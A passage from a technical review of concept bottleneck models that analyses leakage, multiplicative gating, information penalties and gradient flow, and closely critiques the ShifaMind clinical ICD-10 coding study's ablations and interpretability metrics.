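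The proof allows every label to use every concept. If each label may use only five, its weights must be a combination of five directions, and the model cannot represent most classifiers. *VLG-CBM* therefore recommends comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, the average number of non-zero weights per label. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) restricts access to concepts by replacing the single layer with a decision tree. Each branching point uses its own small set of concepts, so a cat class need not use concepts meant for vehicles.

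Tapli and colleagues change the concept encoder instead. They give it two layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and train it to reproduce concept scores from a model that matches images with text. They argue that predictions must then pass through the concepts, but the encoder's second layer and the label predictor are still two matrices in a row, so they collapse into one linear classifier on the hidden layer. The concepts matter because training shaped the hidden layer to predict them, but that layer can also hold other useful information.

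The change lowers accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Tapli and colleagues report 82.3% for their bottleneck and 91.3% for a linear probe on the same features, a gap of 9.0 points. Training the label predictor to match both the probe's outputs and the true labels narrows the gap to 5.8 points. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the same step narrows it from 13.7 points to 11.9. Imitating the probe may bring leakage back, and Tapli and colleagues say this needs checking.

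### Why squeezing the scores does not close the gap

Passing the raw scores through the logistic function σ would seem to break the collapse, since σ is not linear. The argument that follows is an original derivation, not a published theorem, but it needs only the fact that σ is almost a straight line near zero:

σ(εu) ≈ ½ + εu/4

Take any linear classifier of rank k or less and write one of its logits as Σ wᵢuᵢ + b, where each uᵢ is a raw score. Shrink every raw score by a small factor ε before squeezing it, and enlarge every label weight to 4wᵢ/ε. The new logit is

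Σ (4wᵢ/ε) σ(εuᵢ) + b − (2/ε) Σ wᵢ ≈ Σ wᵢuᵢ + b

The error is at most ε² Σ |wᵢ||uᵢ|³ / 12, so if the raw scores are bounded, a small enough ε makes it negligible. With u = 2, w = 1 and ε = 0.1, the squeezed score is 0.5498 and the enlarged weight is 40. Multiplying them and adding the new constant, −20, gives 1.993, compared with the original logit of 2. A soft additive bottleneck can therefore approximate any linear classifier of rank at most k, which an unsqueezed bottleneck can represent exactly.

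Ordinary training discourages this solution because all its scores sit near 0.5, which the concept loss penalises heavily. The usual penalty for giving a present concept a score s is −ln s, which is 0.60 at a score of 0.55 and 0.05 at 0.95. Penalties on large weights also discourage it, as does sequential training, which fixes the scores before the labels can influence them. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 rules it out.

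The concept loss barely penalizes a subtler version. In Havasi and colleagues' example, cats and dogs all have both fur and a tail. Suppose the raw scores for "fur" and "tail" are 3.1 and 2.9 for a cat, and 2.9 and 3.1 for a dog. The sigmoid turns these into 0.957 and 0.948 for a cat, and 0.948 and 0.957 for a dog. The model predicts both concepts correctly and confidently for every animal, and the concept loss for the pair is only about 0.0005 higher than if both raw scores were 3. Yet weights of about +110 and −110 turn the difference into a logit of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Near-perfect concept accuracy doesn't prevent this, but a penalty on large weights would, and so would adding noise to the scores, because it would hide a difference of 0.009.

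### What multiplication adds

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, put gates and input-dependent weights into one formula. A layer that combines two inputs x and z computes

f(x, z) = zᵀ𝐖x + zᵀU + Vx + b

The first term multiplies entries of z by entries of x. Grouping the terms that contain x gives (zᵀ𝐖 + V) x, weighted sums of the entries of x whose weights depend on z. If that weight matrix is diagonal, each entry of x is multiplied by its own factor, and the layer is a gate without the usual squashing function.

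Jayakumar and colleagues prove that replacing the linear layers of a ReLU network with these multiplicative layers strictly enlarges the set of functions that the network can represent exactly. The new network can still represent every function the original could, because setting 𝐖 to zero turns each new layer back into an ordinary linear one. Their example of an added function is x², which one multiplicative unit computes by receiving x as both inputs. A ReLU network can't represent x² exactly because its graph consists of a finite number of straight segments, which can't form a parabola.

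The theorem is about exact representation. An ordinary network with enough units can still approximate any continuous function, so the practical gain from multiplication, if any, is a smaller network. In Jayakumar and colleagues' small experiments, the number of parameters needed to learn a gate or a dot product seemed to grow exponentially with input size for an ordinary network but only quadratically for a multiplicative one. Plain addition was easier for the ordinary network. *Exploring the Approximation Capabilities of Multiplicative Neural Networks for Smooth Functions* proves that multiplication saves layers and neurons for certain families of smooth functions. *Gating Enables Curvature* (2026) shows that a gate strictly enlarges what can be represented by a fixed attention layer, the part of a language model that mixes information between words.

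The effect of the weights in a bottleneck still depends on what they are computed from. Weights computed from the concept scores alone, as in the stairwell example, can bring a weak label predictor closer to the ceiling but not above it, whereas weights computed from the encoder's features can raise accuracy past it. Either kind would reduce the measured accuracy loss from the bottleneck, so accuracy alone would not show which kind a model uses.

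How much a gate adds also depends on the encoder. A deep encoder trained jointly with the label predictor can multiply features before the concept layer, so a later gate may add little. With a frozen encoder and a linear concept layer, the gate could be the only component that multiplies features.

### How the label error reaches the encoder

A model may be able to represent a good solution and still not learn it. Training changes each number in proportion to its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as that number changes. For two labels and the usual loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is the predicted probability minus the true label, written δ here. In an additive bottleneck with score s = σ(u) and weight w, the label's gradient for the raw score is

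δ × w × σ′(u), where σ′(u) = s(1 − s)

The last factor peaks at 0.25 when u = 0, and falls to 0.105 at u = 2 and 0.0066 at u = 5. A concept the model is confident about (u = 5) therefore passes back about 1/38 as much of the label's error as an undecided one (u = 0).

Several things limit how much this harms additive bottlenecks. A large w can offset a small σ′. Common training algorithms such as Adam rescale their steps, so a uniformly small gradient need not slow learning. The concept loss also trains u, and with the usual loss its gradient for u is s − c, where c is the true value, which contains no σ′. If the model is confident of a fever that the patient doesn't have, the label loss has little effect on u, but the concept loss still gives a gradient of 0.993. The weak label gradient also makes it hard for the label loss to distort a confident, correct concept, a protection that bottlenecks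 passing on raw values lack.

A gated feature z = g × v, with g = σ(a), behaves differently. By the product rule, the gradient for the feature v is

δ × w × g

and the gradient for the gate's raw value a is

δ × w × v × g(1 − g)

Often both v and a depend on the same encoder feature h. In the gated linear unit that *Pretraining Without Attention* (2022) describes, for example, each is a weighted sum of the same inputs. The two routes then add up:

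dz/dh = g × dv/dh + v × g(1 − g) × da/dh

The table leaves out the common factor δ × w and shows what remains.

| Case | Gradient factor for the score or feature | Gradient factor for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Additive score, u = 0 | 0.25 | – |
| Additive score, u = 5 | 0.0066 | – |
| Gate half open (a = 0), v = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gate open (a = 5), v = 2 | 0.993 | 0.013 |
| Gate closed (a = −5), v = 2 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |
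| Gate half open (a = 0), v = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gate closed (a = −5), v = 0 | 0.0067 | 0 |

When a gate is closed, both the feature and the gate nearly stop learning, because the feature can't influence the label and the gate sits on the flat part of its curve. When the feature is zero but the gate is open, only the gate stops learning. The feature still receives a gradient, and once it moves away from zero the gate can learn again. If the gate is closed and the feature is also zero, neither changes much. The damage lasts only if this happens on nearly every training example, since a gate that closes for some patients can still learn from the others.

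At the start of training, the gated feature's gradient factor is only twice the additive score's (0.5 against 0.25). The gap becomes large once the model is confident. At u = 5, an open gate passes back about 150 times as much gradient as an additive score. But that gradient trains v, which can vary with anything in the input and is the part of the model that the concept annotations constrain least. If a gated model is more accurate, the cause could therefore be smoother training, extra information, or both.

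### When the two losses disagree

In joint training, the label loss and the concept loss both pull on the same raw score. Adding their gradients for a concept that is really present (c = 1) gives

δws(1 − s) − λ(1 − s) = (1 − s)(δws − λ)

where λ is the weight of the concept loss. If δw is no greater than λ, the concept loss wins and the score climbs towards 1. If δw is greater than λ, the two forces balance at s = λ/(δw), and the score settles below 1 even though the concept is present.

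For example, a patient has a cough but not pneumonia, and the model predicts a 43% chance of pneumonia. The cough has a weight of 1.5, so δw = 0.43 × 1.5 ≈ 0.65. With λ = 1, the cough score rises towards 1. With λ = 0.1, it moves towards about 0.16, and the model starts to predict that the patient has no cough, because this makes the diagnosis more accurate. The calculation gives only the direction of the pressure on the score. That pressure weakens as the label error shrinks, other patients also affect the shared encoder, and training may lower the cough's weight instead.

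A good λ thus depends on the sizes of the label weights and errors, which change during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore continually rescales the concept loss to match the running average of the label loss. It does the same for a third loss that penalises leakage, but increases that loss's contribution gradually from zero so that it doesn't disrupt the concepts while the model is still learning them.

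### Penalising excess information

A model can predict every concept correctly and still leak information. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the standard training objective contains no bottleneck, because it rewards each concept's representation zⱼ for predicting the concept cⱼ but does not penalize it for encoding anything else. For example, in a score of 0.93174, the first decimal digit could indicate a fever while the remaining digits encode something different. In the extreme case, zⱼ could encode the whole input and still minimize the concept loss.

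Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, penalizes I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the representation holds about the input beyond the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is based on the squared distance between zⱼ and a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to zⱼ, so small deviations from the target become nearly unreadable. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, deviations with a standard deviation of 0.1 could carry at most 0.007 bits per concept. Because the targets are fixed, a person correcting a concept also knows what value to enter. In standard models that pass on raw values, the person has to use a typical high or low value from the data.

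Almudévar and colleagues withheld some relevant concepts and tested the penalty at three strengths. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, labelled by shape. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. The table gives task accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 91.6 |
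| Standard bottleneck | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 92.7 | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 46.0 | 32.2 | 70.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

The first two columns show this most clearly. The listed concepts carry little information about an object's shape, yet the standard bottleneck is almost perfectly accurate. Under the strong penalty, its accuracy falls to about that of two bottlenecks that pass on only hard concept values, which score 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D. Practically all of the standard model's advantage over them therefore came from information outside the concepts. Concept accuracy would not have revealed this, because every concept model predicted the concepts in these two datasets perfectly.

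The results on photographs are harder to interpret. Compared with the standard bottleneck, a strong penalty lowers accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 on CUB and 2.4 on AwA2. Almudévar and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes is removed by the representation once the listed concepts are known. The strong penalty cut this from 28.1% to zero on MPI3D, but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10. Most of the extra information was still getting through on CIFAR-10, so the small loss of accuracy there is weak evidence that a strict bottleneck does little harm to accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult on varied images.

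Galliamov and colleagues penalise I(X; C), all the information that the concept scores hold about the input, and report the opposite effect on accuracy. Because the model computes its scores from the input alone, this total splits into two parts:

I(Zⱼ; X) = I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

The first part is the information about the concept that the scores should carry, and the second is the excess that minimal models are designed to remove. A penalty on the total discourages both, so the concept and label losses have to offset it to preserve the useful part. Galliamov and colleagues offer two versions of the penalty, one that estimates the total directly and one that replaces it with quantities that are easier to estimate.

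On CUB, the two versions raised the accuracy of a joint bottleneck with soft scores from 70.8% to 72.6% and 72.7%, and that of an independent bottleneck with hard scores from 64.4% to about 69%. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, they raised the joint model's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.0% and 86.0%, close to the unconstrained model's 86.6%. On AwA2, the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. A standard score for impurities in individual concepts also fell on CUB, from 4.7 to 2.0 for the joint model.

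A higher accuracy doesn't contradict the ceiling if the original model was below what its scores allowed. A penalty can help such a model generalise to new images, as penalties on large weights often do. The proposed mechanism is less convincing. Galliamov and colleagues found that their plain bottlenecks sometimes held less information about the input than the penalised ones, and suggest that the plain models "over-compress". If so, the gain can't simply come from removing information. Tests of six penalty strengths were inconclusive and showed no steady relationship like the one in the minimal models. The gain on CUB is also small compared with the nearly nine points that the unpenalised joint model gained from longer training.

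Espinosa Zarlenga, who accepts some leakage, objects to the aim of removing it. When the concept list is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain the label, even in a model without leakage. He instead trains the model to predict the label correctly when every concept has its true value, so that corrections still work despite the leaked information. When he trained bottlenecks on CUB with concept lists of different lengths, shorter lists reduced accuracy most in models that restrict leakage, such as independently trained ones.

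## The direct test: additive and multiplicative bottlenecks on clinical coding

The most direct published test of multiplicative against additive bottlenecks comes from ShifaMind, a hospital coding system that Syed and Lu released in May 2026. On the same encoder and data, their gated model reached a macro-F1 of 0.712, while an additive bottleneck reached 0.164. They attribute the gap to the form of the bottleneck, but the two models differ in more than the gate, and one of the paper's ablations closes nearly all of the gap without any concepts.

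### The task and its concepts

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, and clinical coders translate it into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). Hospitals use the codes for billing, and researchers use them to track disease. One stay usually gets several codes, so a model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each code. Syed and Lu use 113,918 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, with 79,742 for training and 17,088 each for validation and testing.

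The models predict 50 common codes. This benchmark usually uses the 50 most frequent, but here three of those are replaced with low potassium, high potassium and a raised white cell count. The original three (two record where an injury happened, one records contact with COVID-19) were dropped because notes rarely give evidence for them and early experiments produced F1 scores near zero on them. The results are therefore not strictly comparable with those in other papers. The benchmark is also much easier than real clinical coding. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, call tests on the top 50 codes an oversimplification, because real coders choose among thousands.

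The concept list has 160 entries, nearly all single words, such as "fever", "hypotension", "insulin" and "stent". Each code has at least one matching concept, and some concepts nearly name a code, such as "gout" for the gout diagnosis and "palliative" for palliative care. Others are so vague that a person could hardly check them. For example, the list includes "elevated" and "weight" without specifying what is elevated or whether the weight is high or low.

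The concept labels come from a rule-based program called NegEx rather than from doctors. It looks for each concept word and checks the six tokens on either side for phrases such as "no", "denies" or "was ruled out". It marks the concept as present if at least one mention is not negated. On a sample of 5,000 notes, the negation check removed 10.8% of the matches that a plain keyword search would have found. The average note has 24.7 concepts. Syed and Lu acknowledge that errors remain and suggest having experts label a small subset as a check.

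### How ShifaMind computes a diagnosis

The encoder is BioClinical ModernBERT, a language model adapted to medical text. It gives every token in the note a vector of 768 numbers. A special token at the start has the vector pₜ, which serves as a summary of the whole note.

The next stage uses 160 concept queries, which are learned vectors, one for each concept. Each query assigns a weight to every token and takes a weighted average of the tokens' features, a process called attention. The "fever" query would ideally put most of its weight on words about fever. This gives 160 vectors Z₁ to Z₁₆₀, and the model averages them into one:

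p_c = (Z₁ + … + Z₁₆₀) / 160

Syed and Lu call p_c the concept-grounded representation. A small network then computes 768 gates from the summary and p_c together, and the gated vector goes to the label predictor:

g = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁[pₜ; p_c] + b₁) + b₂)

z = LayerNorm(g ⊙ p_c)

logits = W_d z + b_d

Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry.

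A separate layer uses the summary to compute the concept scores that a clinician sees, as σ(W_c pₜ + b_c). The label predictor never receives these scores. Syed and Lu acknowledge this, including in the caption to their system diagram.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

total loss = 2.0 × diagnosis loss + 0.5 × alignment loss + 0.3 × concept loss

The diagnosis loss is a focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the model already gets right with confidence. The concept loss compares the displayed scores with the NegEx labels. The alignment loss pulls p_c towards the same direction as pₜ, which is odd if p_c is supposed to hold only the part of the note that concerns concepts, but this turns out to matter little.

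The additive model has the same encoder, diagnosis loss, learning rate and training schedule. It computes 160 concept scores from pₜ and takes a weighted sum of them for each code, so the displayed scores determine the diagnosis.

### The results

All models predict a code when its probability exceeds 0.5. The other systems in the table are coding models without a concept layer. Syed and Lu retrained them on the same data.

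| Model | Macro-F1 | Macro-AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ShifaMind | 0.712 | 0.942 |
| ShifaMind without the alignment loss | 0.715 | 0.945 |
| ShifaMind with pₜ in place of p_c | 0.689 | 0.936 |
| Additive bottleneck | 0.164 | 0.699 |
| LAAT | 0.711 | 0.947 |
| KEPT | 0.687 | 0.941 |
| CAML | 0.674 | 0.939 |
| PLM-ICD | 0.650 | 0.929 |
| GKI-ICD | 0.649 | 0.930 |

LAAT, the strongest of the ordinary models, comes from *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text* (Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2020). It reads the note with a recurrent network and computes separate attention weights for each code. ShifaMind ties with it on macro-F1 (the 95% interval for the difference is −0.001 to 0.003) and is slightly but significantly worse at ranking codes. So a gated model with a concept display can match a good ordinary model on this task, at least in one training run.

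The comparison with LAAT doesn't show how much accuracy the bottleneck loses, because LAAT has a different encoder. Syed and Lu did not train BioClinical ModernBERT with a plain label predictor on top. The closest comparison is with the variant that uses pₜ in place of p_c, and ShifaMind scores 0.023 higher than that variant.

The additive bottleneck loses far more accuracy than the few points such bottlenecks typically lose elsewhere. Its macro-F1 is 0.341 on the 16 most common codes, 0.124 on the next 16 and 0.042 on the 18 rarest, where ShifaMind still scores 0.677. ShifaMind's *Interpretable ICD-10 coding leaderboard*, the project's current web page, also lists three general-purpose chatbots that were prompted but not trained on the task, with scores between 0.343 and 0.435. The additive bottleneck trained on nearly 80,000 notes, yet its overall score is less than half that of the weakest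 chatbot. This looks more like a failed training run than the effect of a concept layer.

### The proposed explanation

Syed and Lu give two reasons for the gap. The additive model compresses 768 numbers into 160, which limits its capacity, and the logistic function weakens the gradient that reaches the encoder. They measured how strongly the logits respond to small changes in the summary pₜ and reported 1.314 for ShifaMind and 0.034 for the additive model, a ratio of about 39.

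The capacity argument is weak as it stands. By the rank argument, 160 scores are enough to represent any linear classifier of 50 codes. The concept loss restricts how the model can use those scores, but the concepts include "gout" and "palliative", so even a bottleneck whose scores encoded only their concepts should predict several codes well.

The gradient argument is more plausible, since confident concept scores pass back little of the label's error, but the concept loss and the optimiser can make up for that. A ratio measured after training also can't distinguish cause from effect, because a model that has learned little about the diagnoses will have logits that respond weakly to the note, whatever stopped it from learning.

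### Most of the gap closes without concepts

In the most informative ablation, Syed and Lu remove the concept queries and replace p_c with the plain summary pₜ. They keep the gate, the normalisation and the width of 768. The concepts can then affect the diagnosis only through the concept loss, which still influences the shared encoder.

This model scores 0.689 in macro-F1, recovering 0.525 of the 0.548 points that separate the additive model from ShifaMind, or about 96%. It also recovers 98% of the gap in AUROC, so the concept representation was not needed to regain this much of the accuracy.

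The concept queries account for the last 0.023. Syed and Lu take this as evidence that concept grounding helps, but it may show only that attention helps. The queries let the label predictor draw on every token in the note, while the variant without them must rely on the summary at the first token. The queries also add trainable weights. A fair control would keep 160 queries but initialize them with random vectors instead of concept names. If it also scored 0.712, the concept names would not have improved the score.

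There is some reason to expect that, because no term in the loss ties the "fever" query to fever. The names affect only where the queries start, and training can then move them anywhere. Syed and Lu say that they have not shown a one-to-one match between queries and concepts, and that p_c should not count as a set of validated concept detectors.

Averaging removes what was left of the distinction. Suppose there were only two queries, and "fever" put a weight of 0.8 on some word while "gout" put 0.2 on it. The average is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the weights were swapped. The label predictor receives only the mean, so swapping the two queries changes no diagnosis. An average of 160 weighted averages of the same tokens is itself a weighted average of those tokens (strictly, one for each of the attention layer's parallel heads). The concept stage is therefore a learned way to summarise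 the note, and its output can hold anything the encoder stored in the tokens.

### What else differs between the two models

The label predictor receives 160 numbers in the additive model and 768 in the gated one, so the bottleneck's width changes along with its form. Syed and Lu say that only the form changes, and that it is the "sole source" of the difference in performance, but the paper includes no model that passes on 768 numbers without a gate. The term "capacity-matched" is accurate for the additive baseline's encoder but not for what follows it.

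KEPT's score of 0.687 hints at how an ungated version might do. KEPT is a language model that produces a 768-number vector for each code and takes a weighted sum of it, with no gate. Its score shows that a wide, ungated label predictor can get close to 0.7 on these data, but its encoder and training differ from ShifaMind's, so this result can't replace the missing run.

The models also differ in where the concept loss acts. In the additive model, it acts directly on the 160 scores that determine the diagnosis, so the same scores have to fit both NegEx's output and the diagnosis codes. In ShifaMind, it acts on a side branch, so the label predictor doesn't have to fit NegEx's output.

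Layer normalisation may matter more than any of these. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, but it follows from the published settings. In the additive model, the gradient of a logit with respect to the concept scores is that code's list of 160 weights. Syed and Lu report that this gradient has an average length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 0.645, so a typical weight is about 0.645/√160, or 0.05. A concept with that weight, going from absent to present, would raise a code's probability from 10% to 10.5%. Even if all of a code's weight were on one concept, the probability would rise only from 10% to 17%, which is too little for evidence as strong as the word "gout" is for the gout code.

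The training schedule probably explains why the weights are so small. With a batch size of 8, five passes through the data make about 49,840 steps. The learning rate peaks at 0.00002 and averages half of that, and the optimiser, a version of Adam, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. A weight can therefore change by about 0.5 over the whole run, and only if nearly every step changes it in the same direction. If the label predictor started from the default random weights in PyTorch, the software library that early versions of ShifaMind used, the average length was already 0.577 before training. A final value of 0.645 would mean that the weights had barely changed from their random starting values. That would explain both the poor AUROC and the poor F1, since random weights rank codes badly.

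ShifaMind uses the same learning rate, but its weights act on a longer vector and can shift a logit further. In the additive model, an average note with 25 concepts fully present and the rest absent is a vector of length 5, so weights of length 0.645 can shift a logit by at most 3.2. After layer normalisation, and before the learned scale, ShifaMind's vector has length √768, or 27.7, so the same weights could shift a logit by almost 18. A learning rate that suits ShifaMind can therefore be too low for the additive model. Syed and Lu report no attempt to tune the additive model's learning rate, although they gave LAAT and CAML a rate 50 times higher. Raising the rate for the additive label predictor alone would test this with little compute.

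### The threshold, the seed and earlier versions

Many papers on clinical coding use validation data to choose the probability threshold for assigning a code. Syed and Lu fix it at 0.5 for every model, arguing that tuning adds a degree of freedom that depends on how well each model's probabilities are calibrated. But results at a fixed threshold also depend on calibration, because a model whose probabilities are all too low will miss most codes at 0.5. At 0.5, ShifaMind has higher macro-recall than LAAT (0.761 against 0.683) but lower precision (0.674 against 0.757), so they might not tie on F1 at a different threshold. The additive model's recall is only 0.162. A lower threshold would surely help it, but would not improve its AUROC of 0.699.

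Two earlier versions of the project's website show how much such choices can affect the results. Both are undated and promotional, and describe an older encoder with slightly over a hundred concepts. ShifaMind's *We Beat GPT-4 by 29% With 100% Explainability* gives results at both kinds of threshold. An early gated model trails LAAT by 0.028 with tuned thresholds (0.436 against 0.464) and by 0.091 at a threshold of 0.5 (0.293 against 0.384). The same page reports 0.212 for the additive bottleneck.

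ShifaMind's *Clinical AI that explains itself* lists scores of 0.440 for the additive model and 0.473 for the gated one, both with tuned thresholds. The gap of 0.033 is about a seventeenth of the gap in the paper, and the additive model beats two of the ordinary coding models in the comparison. Neither site describes its methods well enough to show what changed, and figures from a sales page are weak evidence. But the additive bottleneck evidently doesn't have to collapse on this kind of data, since it did far better with an older encoder than with the new one.

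Syed and Lu also trained each configuration only once, which they attribute to limited computing power. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test patients, so the interval of 0.545 to 0.552 for the main gap reflects variation in the choice of patients but not in training. Ordinary variation between runs would not produce a gap of 0.548, but it could easily produce the 0.003 gained by dropping the alignment loss, and perhaps the 0.023 from the concept queries. Repeating the additive run would also show whether it fails every time.

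### The no-bypass property

Syed and Lu rely mainly on ShifaMind's architecture to argue that it still predicts through concepts. The encoder has no direct path to the label predictor. The summary pₜ affects the diagnosis only by scaling the entries of p_c, so if p_c were zero, every note would get the same logits. The project's current web page describes this as a guarantee. One of the older sites presented it as a "completeness" score of 1.0, but that score doesn't test accuracy and isn't the measure Yeh and colleagues defined.

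The statement about zero is correct but conveys very little. It also holds for the variant that replaces p_c with pₜ and has no concept representation, because setting the gated vector to zero makes the output constant there too. The statement also doesn't imply that a weaker concept signal gives a weaker diagnosis. Layer normalisation divides by the vector's own spread, so with the gates held fixed, shrinking p_c to a hundredth of its size leaves the logits practically unchanged. Shrinking p_c matters only if it reaches exactly zero, which never happens for a real note.

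Scaling can also carry as much information as a direct path. Suppose p_c has two entries and is (1, 1) for every patient, so it holds no information. Let the gates be (0.9, 0.1) for notes that mention pneumonia and (0.1, 0.9) for the rest. After normalisation, the label predictor receives (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and a weight of 1 on the first entry separates the two groups perfectly. All the information used for the diagnosis came from pₜ through the gates. ShifaMind has 768 gates, which give it ample capacity to do this.

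Whether training uses that room is an empirical question. Syed and Lu report a gradient sensitivity of 1.314 to p_c and also 1.314 to pₜ, which reaches the logits through the gates. If both figures are right, the diagnosis depends as strongly on the encoder summary as on the concept-grounded representation. One of them may be a mistake, though, because gradients with respect to two different vectors are unlikely to agree to three decimals.

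If a doctor sees "fever 0.9" on the display but knows the patient had no fever, correcting the score won't change the diagnosis. The display may still be useful as a list of what the note mentions.

### Three measures of interpretability

To support the architectural argument, Syed and Lu compare the two bottlenecks on three measures, and ShifaMind wins on all of them.

| Measure | What it computes | ShifaMind | Additive |
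|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-supported true positive rate | Share of true diagnoses that the model finds while also correctly predicting a related concept | 0.704 | 0.147 |
| Concept influence magnitude | Average length of the gradient of a diagnosis logit | 1.314 | 0.645 |
| Concept-conditioned recall | Share of true diagnoses found when a given concept is present | 0.836 | 0.361 |

The first metric can't exceed recall, because it counts only diagnoses that the model found. Macro-recall is 0.761 for ShifaMind and 0.162 for the additive model. Dividing the first metric by recall gives about 92% for ShifaMind and 91% for the additive model. Once either model finds a diagnosis, a correct related concept accompanies it almost equally often, so the nearly fivefold difference in the table is a difference in recall. The similar percentages also suggest that the additive model's concept scores were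 reasonably good, at least for the diagnoses it found, which again points to the step from scores to diagnosis as the weak spot. The paper reports no concept accuracy figures that would settle this.

A concept counts as related to a diagnosis if it is one of the five that correlate most with that diagnosis in the training data. For high cholesterol, these are aspirin, hypertension, coronary, cabg (a heart bypass operation) and diabetes. Cholesterol is on the concept list but is not one of the five. ShifaMind's concept scores come from the side branch, so a correct score alongside a correct diagnosis shows that the note supports both, but not that one led to the other.

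Concept-conditioned recall is recall computed only on patients whose notes mention a given concept. The NegEx labels identify those patients, so a model with no concepts could score well on it, as LAAT probably would.

The influence measure takes gradients with respect to p_c in one model and the concept scores in the other. Such gradients depend on units. If height is recorded in metres instead of centimetres, its weight must be 100 times larger to give the same prediction, though height matters no more than before. Syed and Lu added the comparison at pₜ because they recognised the problem of differing dimensions. That comparison puts both models on the same footing, but it measures the influence of the encoder summary, when the quantity of interest is the influence of the concept layer.

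None of the three measures was run on the variant without concept queries. That variant had an F1 of 0.689 and the same concept branch, so it would presumably have done well on the first and third. This would have shown that a model can do well on those two measures without its diagnoses passing through concepts.

### Masking concept words

The last piece of evidence is a behavioural test in which Syed and Lu sampled 1,000 correct diagnoses and hid the five concept words most correlated with each diagnosis wherever they appeared in the note. At least one of the words appeared in 917 cases. The probability of the target diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the patient's other diagnoses. The target's probability fell more than that of the other diagnoses in 631 of the 917 cases (69%).

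ShifaMind clearly responds to these words, and fairly selectively, but almost any competent coding model would do the same. The five words for high blood pressure include "hypertension", and hiding the name of the disease would probably reduce any model's accuracy. Syed and Lu ran the test only on ShifaMind, so there is no ordinary model to compare it with. They also note that the matching is purely lexical, so it misses paraphrases and hides negated mentions as well as affirmed ones.

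Hiding words changes the input to the whole network, so we can't tell from it which internal route the information took. A more direct test of reliance is to intervene on the concept layer. Ranjbar and colleagues remove the concept channels that most support a prediction and compare the effect with removing random ones. The equivalent in ShifaMind would be to drop the "fever" vector from the average of 160 vectors and see whether the diagnoses that depend on fever change more than others. Syed and Lu present the masking result as evidence of sensitivity to concepts, not as proof that particular concepts drive particular diagnoses, and that is about as much as the result supports.

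### An experiment that would isolate the gate

To find out what multiplication contributes, width and gating have to vary separately. That takes four models.

| Numbers reaching the label predictor | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.164, but with a concept loss and squeezed scores, and no layer normalisation | not run |
| 768 | not run | 0.712 |

All four models would start from the same p_c, which the two narrow models would reduce from 768 numbers to 160 with a learned matrix. Every model would use layer normalisation, and no concept loss would act on the path to the diagnosis. The difference across a row is then the effect of the gate, and the difference down a column is the effect of width. If the wide model without a gate scores around 0.7, the gate adds little and the paper's explanation fails. If both ungated models do badly and both gated models do well, Syed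 and Lu are right that form is important. If the gate helps only the narrow model, it is a substitute for width.

A fifth run would restore the concept loss and the logistic function to the narrow model without a gate. Any resulting drop in accuracy would come from making the 160 numbers behave like concept scores, and anyone who wants a real concept bottleneck has to accept that drop. Running the narrow gated model twice would also help, once with gates computed from the encoder and once with gates computed only from the 160 numbers. Both versions add multiplication, but only the first also gives the label predictor extra information.

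Each model needs several seeds, and its own learning rate and threshold chosen on validation data. These experiments would need little compute. Syed and Lu report 10 to 12 hours on one GPU for each of their two bottlenecks, so four models with five seeds each would take 200 to 240 hours, plus tuning. The most informative missing experiment, a single run of the wide model without a gate, would take about half a day.

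The closest existing result comes from a different field, lung nodule assessment. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) compares bottlenecks with and without gates on the same encoder and finds nearly the same AUROC for both (0.8425 and 0.8428). However, its gates switch image patches on and off, and the gated model reached only 0.8041 without extra supervision.

Nobody seems to have replicated ShifaMind or published a reply to it. The Syed and Lu entry on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has no comments, and it links to a demonstration but not to a trained model or dataset. Anyone who wants to fill in the two empty cells will probably have to rebuild the system from the paper's equations.

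## Experiments with richer label predictors and side channels

ShifaMind differs from its additive baseline in several ways, so we can't attribute the accuracy gap to any one of them. Other researchers have relaxed the weighted sum in smaller steps. Some let the label predictor combine the same concept scores in more complicated ways, while others represent each concept with more numbers or add a side channel. Higher accuracy could mean that the model has learned how concepts interact, or that it uses information the concepts don't contain.

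### When a weighted sum is already enough

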